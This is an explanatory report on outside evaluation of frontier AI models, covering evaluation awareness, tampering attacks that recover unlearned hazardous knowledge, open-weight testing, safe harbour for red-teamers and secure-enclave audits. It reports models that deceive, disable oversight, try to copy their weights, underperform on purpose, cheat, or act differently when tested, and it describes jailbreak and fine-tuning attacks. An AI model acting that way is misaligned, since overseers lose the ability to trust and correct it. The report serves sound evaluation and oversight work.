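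Recognition probably isn't random, because scenarios that offer an obvious opportunity to do wrong are more likely to look like tests, and those runs matter most. If recognition were random, a rate of 6.5% would barely change the 1% bound.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects black-box results. The measured rates don't support a claim that strong, and Apollo, as an evaluator, has an interest in getting more access. But the o3 experiment shows that the effect can be large. Apollo wants developers to give outside evaluators access to activations, so they can look for awareness the model doesn't express, and to any tools used to suppress that awareness. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

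Ordinary API access may be becoming less useful for this work. Opus 5.5 has a safeguard that stops API users with accounts created since 31 August from editing the model's earlier context, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic introduced it to make the model harder to copy. Outsiders would probably need an exemption to repeat the o3 experiment on Opus 5.5.

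### Abilities that prompts do not bring out

Objections to relying on outputs predate concerns about evaluation awareness. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that studying behaviour alone rarely gives a general understanding of a system, and that black-box tests can be unreliable and offer little help in fixing faults. Apollo Research, which contributed to the paper, adds in its summary (2024) that seeing a model do the right thing gives less assurance than knowing it does so for the right reason.

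A year later, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument experimentally in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose chosen knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology. They saved each method's model at eight stages and added one published model, for a total of 65.

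They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five searched for inputs that would make the model answer. The other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table shows the share of multiple-choice biology questions that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
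|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the RR model had lost nearly all the hazardous knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. Two of the five input attacks even used the model's gradients to choose their words, which a black-box evaluator could not do. TAR models resisted tampering best, but their output was often not fluent.

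Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a secret input attack from UK AISI on 60. Fine-tuning needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it may have taught the models a little, but so few examples are unlikely to explain such large gains.

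Users of a closed model usually cannot tamper with it, so tampering attacks may overstate the danger from those users. Che and colleagues treat this possible overestimate as a safety margin, much as engineers test a building with more weight than it will carry. Evaluators cannot search all possible inputs, since there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, but fine-tuning gives them a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. However, the evidence comes from one small model and its variants, and larger models may respond differently. Evaluators can check this with *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of many tampering attacks and defences.

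### What output testing has caught, and at what cost

Black-box tests have still found serious problems. Since late 2024, Apollo Research has shown that models including OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro can deceive people in pursuit of a goal. Models disabled oversight, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, deliberately did badly on capability tests and kept deceiving people when questioned repeatedly. METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating without access to the model's activations or weights.

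*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the general case for output testing, which examines the actual system instead of a description, works on any kind of model, and is easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in other use, which recent models do not always do.

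The burden on the developer is modest. METR tested Opus 5.5 in two working weeks without a fee, and the weights stayed with Anthropic. Developers also supply the computing credits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens. The evaluator's workload is likely to grow because it has to keep building harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

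Output testing is most persuasive when it finds a problem. If a model completes a dangerous task, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test. Bad behaviour in a test is slightly weaker evidence, because the model may have thought the situation was fictional, but it still gives the developer something to investigate. A clean result has all the weaknesses described above. A developer can reasonably delay a release because of an output test, but should not rely on one alone to justify releasing a model that could do great harm.

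### Which additions to ask for first

Evaluators who cannot get white-box access can ask for smaller additions. For a broad test of a new closed model, a sensible order is:

1. The raw chain of thought. The model produces it anyway, so providing it costs the developer little beyond the risk of leaks. It can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused or held back, and whether it planned to cheat. It is not a complete record, as the Mythos Preview figures show, and training can change it. In April, METR gave four models a small amount of fine-tuning to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. On different tasks, their success at this rose from an average of 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it took little training.

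2. A helpful-only version. Biology and hacking evaluators should ask for this first, because refusals can hide what a model knows. Anthropic used a variant of this kind to measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version does not reveal knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, or abilities the model hides for some other reason.

3. A fine-tuning interface. This is the best check for hidden abilities short of white-box access, on the evidence of Che and colleagues. It costs more than the first two additions because the developer must isolate the modified model and the evaluator must prepare data.

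4. More time. It comes fourth because more weeks of ordinary prompting run into the same limits. For an evaluator with only a few days it should come first. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

5. Output probabilities. They help most with rare answers of a single token: an evaluator can read a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one query instead of sampling 30,000 times. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this precision can partly make up for a short testing period. It helps much less with long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what happens along the way.

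## What can be tested without the developer's cooperation?

Outsiders can test a model without its developer's help by using the published weights or, if there are none, the product that the company sells to the public. Published weights allow much deeper testing because anyone with enough hardware can run, inspect and retrain the model, but evaluators have so far done only some of the testing this makes possible.

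### How evaluators test published weights

METR's work on Chinese models in 2025 was an early example of testing without the developer's cooperation. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes METR's test of R1, a reasoning model, on a copy that another company hosted. METR gave R1 76 tasks, many of them in hacking, AI research and software engineering, and estimated a 50% time horizon of 35 minutes, about the same as the best models of seven months earlier. In June 2025, METR published another evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models.

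Testing R1 without DeepSeek's help was harder. R1 could not call tools in the usual way, so METR had it write its commands as marked blocks of code. METR noticeably improved R1's results with less than a week of adjusting the harness, and engineers who knew the model might have improved them further. METR also discarded about 3% of runs because the host's service was unstable. It warned that its method would not catch a model that deliberately underperformed.

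Anyone may test an open model, but it may still go untested. Finding a host to run one is a recurring problem. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the host must run the model correctly and keep no data, because most of the tasks are private. An evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't promise to cover every notable model, and between December 2025 and May 2026 it added eight closed models to its chart and no open ones.

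CAISI, the US government's evaluator, avoids running models on outside hosts. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the Beijing company's model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June, and CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

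| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in public code) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

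Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On a private coding test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. An evaluator with private tasks can check a developer's claims in ways that rerunning public tests doesn't allow, because models may have seen the public problems during training.

CAISI compares models across many tests using a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI reports, a model's odds of success rise tenfold with every 400 points. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar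 overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

These comparisons still needed help from the American developers. CAISI tested the closed models' abilities on versions the public cannot get, with system-level safeguards (filters outside the model itself) switched off. An outsider without that access could have measured GLM-5.2 just as well, but would have had more trouble measuring how far it trailed the closed models.

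### How far behind are open models in hacking?

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. One part of the study gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. The tasks ranged from problems for technical people with little security knowledge to those for experts with over ten years' experience.

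The other part used simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

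The size of the gap depends on the model and on what the test measures. The table also includes CAISI's April test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Open model | Evaluator and measure | Months behind comparable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
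| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Just under 7 |

UK AISI estimates the overall gap in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also did little to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate suggests how long people who defend computer networks have before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

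The institutes can also test a model before its weights are released. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 as a product on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

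### What evaluators have left undone

None of these evaluations included retraining a model to remove its refusals, although published weights make that possible. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten long tasks in which it had to build working attacks. CAISI notes that these results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. Testing with the fine-tuning attacks of Che and colleagues would be a natural next step.

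Evaluators can also miss behaviour that appears only in some settings. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of it. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

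Hardware is a growing obstacle to testing open-weight models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one common program for running the model needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A university group can download the weights but may be unable to run the model. It could pay a hosting company to run it, but would then usually lose access to the model's internals.

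### Testing the public product

Researchers can test a closed model by opening an ordinary account or buying API access, sending a set of prompts, and grading the answers. A careful team records the date, model version and settings, and repeats each prompt because the same prompt can get different answers. The chat product and the API need separate tests, since the chat product may add its own instructions, filters and memory.

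Researchers who test an AI product as ordinary customers face the same safeguards as everyone else, so this is a good way to test those safeguards. If the researchers can get dangerous instructions out of the product, so can someone else. It is a poor way to measure what the model can do, because refusals and filters can hide an ability.

Filters may also affect published rankings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, a November test by the Israeli firm A Security showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finding 93% of the flaws planted in test websites, while the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86% per run. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters for its test and found the strongest closed model well ahead of GLM-5.2. The two tests used different models and tasks, so filters are only one possible reason for the different results.

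Companies also change their products, which makes findings hard to repeat. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Developers often let API customers choose a dated version, which solves much of this problem until the developer withdraws that version. Users of a chat product usually can't choose one.

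Rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use a model, make some tests impractical. Looking for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs requires 30,000 runs, which would take 300 days on an account that allowed 100 a day.

The most serious obstacle is that this research can violate companies' terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards. Researchers must try to bypass safeguards to test them. A company monitoring its users may mistake a researcher for a criminal, and a ban can end a project halfway through. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced images from films. Researchers may also fear a lawsuit, even if companies rarely bring one.

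### The proposal for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for two promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its products in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that work.

A company that promised only not to sue researchers could still stop a study by closing their accounts. To protect those accounts, the company has to work out which ones belong to genuine researchers, and it has an interest in excluding its critics. The paper therefore suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. It argues that the companies' own researcher access programmes are not an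 adequate substitute, because the company chooses who takes part.

More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea, addressed to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. Those promises often did not cover flaws in a model's behaviour, such as a prompt that defeats its refusals.

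Researchers also sought an exemption for AI safety research from the US ban on breaking digital locks, but in October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend one. It reasoned that the obstacles they described came largely from other sources, such as companies' terms and account bans. Even with an exemption, companies could still have closed researchers' accounts.

### Reporting flaws, and what companies have adopted

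A researcher who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. They had to work out that arrangement themselves, and other companies' models could have had the same weakness.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed that researchers follow rules of conduct and report flaws on a standard form, with enough detail for the developer to reproduce the problem. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them. A shared system would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

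Companies have been more willing to offer bounties (payments for reported flaws) than broad protection for outside testers. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological threats. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Such a bounty can improve a product, but the company still controls who tests, what they look for and what the public learns.

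The EU code of practice comes closer to a safe harbour. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. Among other conditions, evaluators must not endanger public safety and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is a much stronger commitment than a bounty, but it protects only evaluators the company has given access under the code, not every researcher with an account.

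In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, published standard safe harbour wording for AI research. Its customers can choose whether to adopt it.

### Could the protection shelter misuse?

The main objection is that criminals could call themselves researchers. Someone who spends a week extracting instructions for a weapon looks the same to a monitoring system whether they plan to report the flaw or exploit it. If a company hesitates to close a suspicious account, a criminal has more time to misuse it.

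A company that approved researchers in advance would keep its filters on and could still suspend anyone who had not registered or who went beyond the agreed scope. It could also require researchers to report serious flaws promptly and keep the dangerous details private. However, approval takes time and may favour established institutions. An appeal after suspension is open to more people, but it helps only after the company has interrupted the work.

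A safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue a researcher, also cannot protect other people or authorise attacks on their computers. In the 2026 incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that their developers had authorised, so researchers who give a commercial model hacking tools would need the same isolation as any professional evaluator. Even a well-meaning researcher creates a risk by collecting and storing a model's most dangerous answers, such as detailed biological instructions. A small group of vetted specialists is better suited to that work than researchers recruited through a general invitation.

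### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Researchers who cannot examine a closed model sometimes study an open one instead. Of what they learn, methods transfer best to the closed model. For example, a team can use an open model to develop a way of detecting deception from activations, then give the code to a closed model's developer to run. The team still has to check that the method works on the closed model, because the two models may represent the same idea differently.

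Attacks developed on open models transfer unevenly to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the internals of open models to find strings of text that defeat refusals, then tried those strings on closed models. The attack worked on 66% of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% of those to Claude 2. An attack that succeeds on an open model is therefore worth trying on a closed one, but its success does not show that the closed model is vulnerable.

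If an open model can carry out an attack, a closed model that outscores it on similar tasks probably can too, but the open model's failure is little evidence that the closed one would fail. Models that score the same on one set of tasks can also differ on others. GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's narrow tasks but did worse on the simulated network and on CAISI's own coding test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models can look strong yet sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the GLM-5.2 results fit his view. UK AISI warns readers not to extend its hacking results to other abilities.

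Findings about safeguards and behaviour transfer worst between models, because they depend on how each company trained its model and what filters it added. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models CAISI tested, and nobody could have estimated those models' refusal rates from GLM-5.2's. Similarly, a study of an open model can show that deception or evaluation awareness is possible and how to look for it, but not how often either occurs in a particular closed model.

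### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Testing without the developer's cooperation usually starts after release, when the developer has already decided that the model is safe enough. The findings can still lead a company to fix or withdraw a closed product. Nobody can recall published weights, so a late discovery about an open model mainly helps its users and the people who defend against it. A gap between the product launch and the release of the weights can leave time for a first assessment, as it did with Kimi K3. The institutes needed only a week, but they ran few tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that the weights followed.

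Developers can also stop publishing weights, or governments can require them to get approval before publishing. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed such a requirement for companies sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the alarm about the proposal is overblown because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology. But they report that others see it as a framework China could later use to regulate its AI industry.

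Neither route lets outsiders test a model that a company uses only internally, and a safe harbour gives them no right to access it. They can test the company's released models, but those may be months older than the one its staff are using.

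## Can outsiders test a model's internals without being given the weights?

Outsiders can test a model's internals without a copy of the weights if their analysis runs on a machine that keeps the weights inside and releases only agreed results. The machine can be the developer's own server, a computer in a supervised room, or a secure enclave. Cryptographic proofs could one day let an evaluator check results without trusting any machine. Evaluators have tried parts of these arrangements on large open models and on one small commercial model, but they have not examined the internals of a closed frontier model in any published pilot.

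### An interface that runs approved analyses

Structured access is an interface that lets outsiders run analyses on a model without holding its weights. The evaluator sends a prompt and a request, for example to check one layer's activations for signs of lying. The developer's server checks that the evaluator has permission, runs the model, performs the analysis and returns the result.

*vLLM-Lens*, UK AISI's tool for open models, shows how a server can do this. It extends vLLM, a common program for running language models. When an evaluator requests internal data, the tool attaches a small piece of code, called a hook, to the model. The hook can copy the activations as each token passes through, or steer the model by adding chosen numbers to them. A server processes many requests together, so the tool tracks which activations belong to which request so that one evaluator can steer the model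 without disturbing anyone else's results.

Researchers can use the activations to run probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise a pattern. UK AISI ran three lie-detection probes over 371 test samples on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights. This took 4 minutes 26 seconds on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Tools that work on models this large are useful because researchers have found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 that they did not find in smaller models.

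The tool reads and steers only the residual stream, the main channel carrying information between layers, so it provides only part of white-box access. UK AISI also had the weights of every model it tested. A developer that opened such an interface to outsiders would have to add permissions, logs and a limit on what leaves the server.

### How much data should leave the server?

An exit limit can slow the theft of a model's weights by capping how much data leaves the server each day. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, so its weights occupy 1 terabyte, or a million megabytes. If the server releases at most 100 megabytes a day, a thief needs 10,000 days, about 27 years, to get all of them out. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions proposals to protect weights this way. The limit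 has to cover all evaluators together, because ten accounts with 100 megabytes a day each could leak the weights in under three years.

The same limit stops evaluators from taking raw activations away, so they have to analyze them on the server. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, full activations take up 3.2 megabytes per token. An evaluator would use up the daily allowance in about 31 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. But if a probe runs on the server and returns one four-byte score per token, the allowance covers 25 million tokens.

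An exit limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. A model's hidden dimension fits in a few bytes, and a description of a training method might fit in a few kilobytes. To protect these, the developer has to control what the results contain as well as how large they are.

### A supervised room at the developer

A developer can also let evaluators work directly with the model on its premises. A typical visit might go like this:

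1. The two sides agree on the questions, the tools, who will attend and what may leave.
2. The developer prepares a computer that can reach the model but not the internet. It checks the evaluators' software before loading it.
3. The evaluators read activations, compute gradients or fine-tune a copy of the model while a member of staff supervises and the system logs each step.
4. A reviewer checks the notes and results for confidential material, and the evaluators leave with the approved version.

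*Frontier AI Auditing* draws on a similar practice in company mergers, the "clean team". This is a small group that may see both companies' secrets but passes on only what the rules allow.

The main advantage of a room is flexibility. Evaluators who see something odd in the activations can write a new test that afternoon. But the developer can watch them work, so it may learn their test questions. Its reviewer could also hold back an embarrassing result by calling it confidential, so the agreement should specify who settles disputes about what may leave the room. The evaluators also have to take the developer's word that the model in the room is the one they asked for.

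There is little public evidence about how often this happens. Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but they name no cases, and they say these evaluators are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Some outsiders may have worked this way under confidentiality agreements without publishing results that others could learn from.

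### Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

An enclave lets two organisations run a test together without showing each other their secrets. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the machine's operator cannot read it. The chip also produces a hardware attestation, a signed statement that proves which code it is running. Trask and colleagues describe the following procedure:

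1. One side rents the machine and starts the agreed software. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of each layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte. The chip signs the hashes with a private key that it derives from secrets burned in at the factory.
3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expected. It also checks that the statement is new, in case someone is replaying an old one.
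4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends the encrypted questions and scoring code.
5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs it, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Attestation proves which code is running, but that code could still copy the questions to the developer, so both sides need to inspect it. If part of the code is a trade secret, its owner can hide that part and have the enclave check that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

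The nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic ran the first trial of this approach for AI evaluation in 2024, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used harmless substitutes for both secrets, with GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's questions. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

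Google DeepMind's August 2026 announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), describes a trial with real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from a private safety benchmark covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on harmful content specific to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

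The trial mainly protected the evaluators. An ordinary API would also have kept the weights at Google, but Google could have seen the questions, and some might have ended up in a later model's training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods neglect evaluators' privacy. Neither evaluator examined activations or other internals. The model ran on a single H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it was presumably far smaller than the largest frontier models.

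The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the full design requires. Google could not rewrite all its code with open-source parts in time, so outsiders could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also owned the cloud service and ran the system that signed and verified the attestation. A developer could reduce the need for this trust by using a rival's cloud, but it would have to be willing to send its encrypted weights there.

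### The ICML architecture for testing internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), adds access to internals, so that evaluators can look for problems such as suppressed abilities and covert mechanisms. The design has three parts:

- Confidential computing, meaning enclaves with attestation, protects the weights and the test while the model runs.
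- A standard Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives evaluators signals from the model's computation without revealing the raw weights.
- A controlled exit handles the results before they leave and limits how much an evaluator could extract.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model still has hazardous biology knowledge after unlearning. The two sides check the attestation, then the evaluator submits a set of questions and uses the interface to request a probe trained to predict the right answers from the model's activations. The probe runs inside the enclave, and the exit releases its accuracy for each layer but none of the activations. If the probe is much more accurate on new questions than the model's written answers are, the model has probably kept some of the knowledge.

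Restricting the output of the evaluator's code can limit a leak even if the code is malicious. For example, suppose the code can output only 1,000 scores, each rounded to a whole percentage from 0 to 100. Each score has 101 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and all 1,000 can carry at most about 830 bytes. The developer has to add up these amounts over repeated sessions, and 830 bytes would still be enough to reveal a small secret such as the model's hidden dimension.

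The paper uses a formal threat model to define what the design must protect against, and it analyses the risks that remain. This analysis can show a limit on what attackers in that model could learn, provided the hardware and software work as specified. It cannot rule out an unknown flaw in the chip. It also cannot show that the signals would reveal a dangerous ability or that the developer loaded the right model. Those questions need experiments. The paper says that the interface still has to be built and tested, and it proposes a small pilot facility.

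The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system, which differ in who has to trust whom, so that more developers might agree to take part. The choice matters because whoever hosts the machines controls physical access to them.

The paper considers the underlying confidential computing ready for production, but other assessments are more cautious. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that enclaves for evaluation were one to four years away and said it was unclear how well they would resist attack. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as ready. Microsoft already offers a confidential service for running language models, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Running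 a model privately for a customer is easier than letting an outsider's code examine the model's activations.

### What the slowdown costs

The best public measurements of an enclave with access to internals come from a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 processors and read its activations with vLLM-Lens. Pour Demain's wider design also includes steering, the gradients of a model's output with respect to its input, and analysis of which specialised parts of the model handle each token.

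The table shows timings from one of the test configurations and the percentages published for GLM-5.1.

| Set-up | Enclave protection off | Enclave protection on | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fast mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Slow mode, without vLLM-Lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| Slow mode, with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

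Normally the main processor records the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and replays them on the graphics processor (GPU) with a single command. The hooks do not run during a replay, so vLLM-Lens turns the recording off, and the main processor has to send every instruction separately. Each extra message takes longer in the enclave because traffic between the two processors is encrypted, but the hooks themselves add little delay.

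The 33% to 38% figure understates the full slowdown, because both sides of the comparison use slow mode. In the table's timings, reading activations inside an enclave takes almost five times as long as ordinary use without one (2.168 seconds against 0.445). Most of the increase comes from losing the fast mode. The slowdown is probably smaller for large batches, since UK AISI found vLLM-Lens only about 20% slower than ordinary vLLM when generating 1,000 answers with an older 30-billion-parameter model. McCann-Sayles and Verma also suggest keeping the fast mode for layers without hooks.

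Most evaluations would still be practical with even a fivefold slowdown, because they use far less computing power than serving a model to the public. Memory is a harder limit. Eight H200s hold about 1.1 terabytes in total, too little for Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as their next step.

### Did the evaluator test the model that people use?

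A developer could give evaluators a well-behaved model and sell a different one, or simply update the model after the test. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a way to detect this:

1. The developer and the evaluator load the encrypted model and the encrypted test into an enclave.
2. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. The record goes into a public log.
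3. The developer also serves the model to users from an enclave. This enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and refuses to start if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record that users can check.

The team built a prototype with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their enclaves could not use GPUs, so the model ran on ordinary processors in a compressed form. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU without an enclave. The cost per 100,000 tokens rose about 48-fold, from $0.12 to $5.80. Using ordinary processors raised the cost by a factor of 21.7, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. The results from GLM-5.1 suggest that newer hardware removes most of this penalty.

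Compression is another problem because the enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, although other settings also differed.

The method works only if the developer also serves the public from enclaves. This is becoming more realistic. *AI Security Priorities* reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to everyday use of their models. Every update needs a new test, and the hash should also cover the system prompt and the filters, because changing either can change the product's behaviour.

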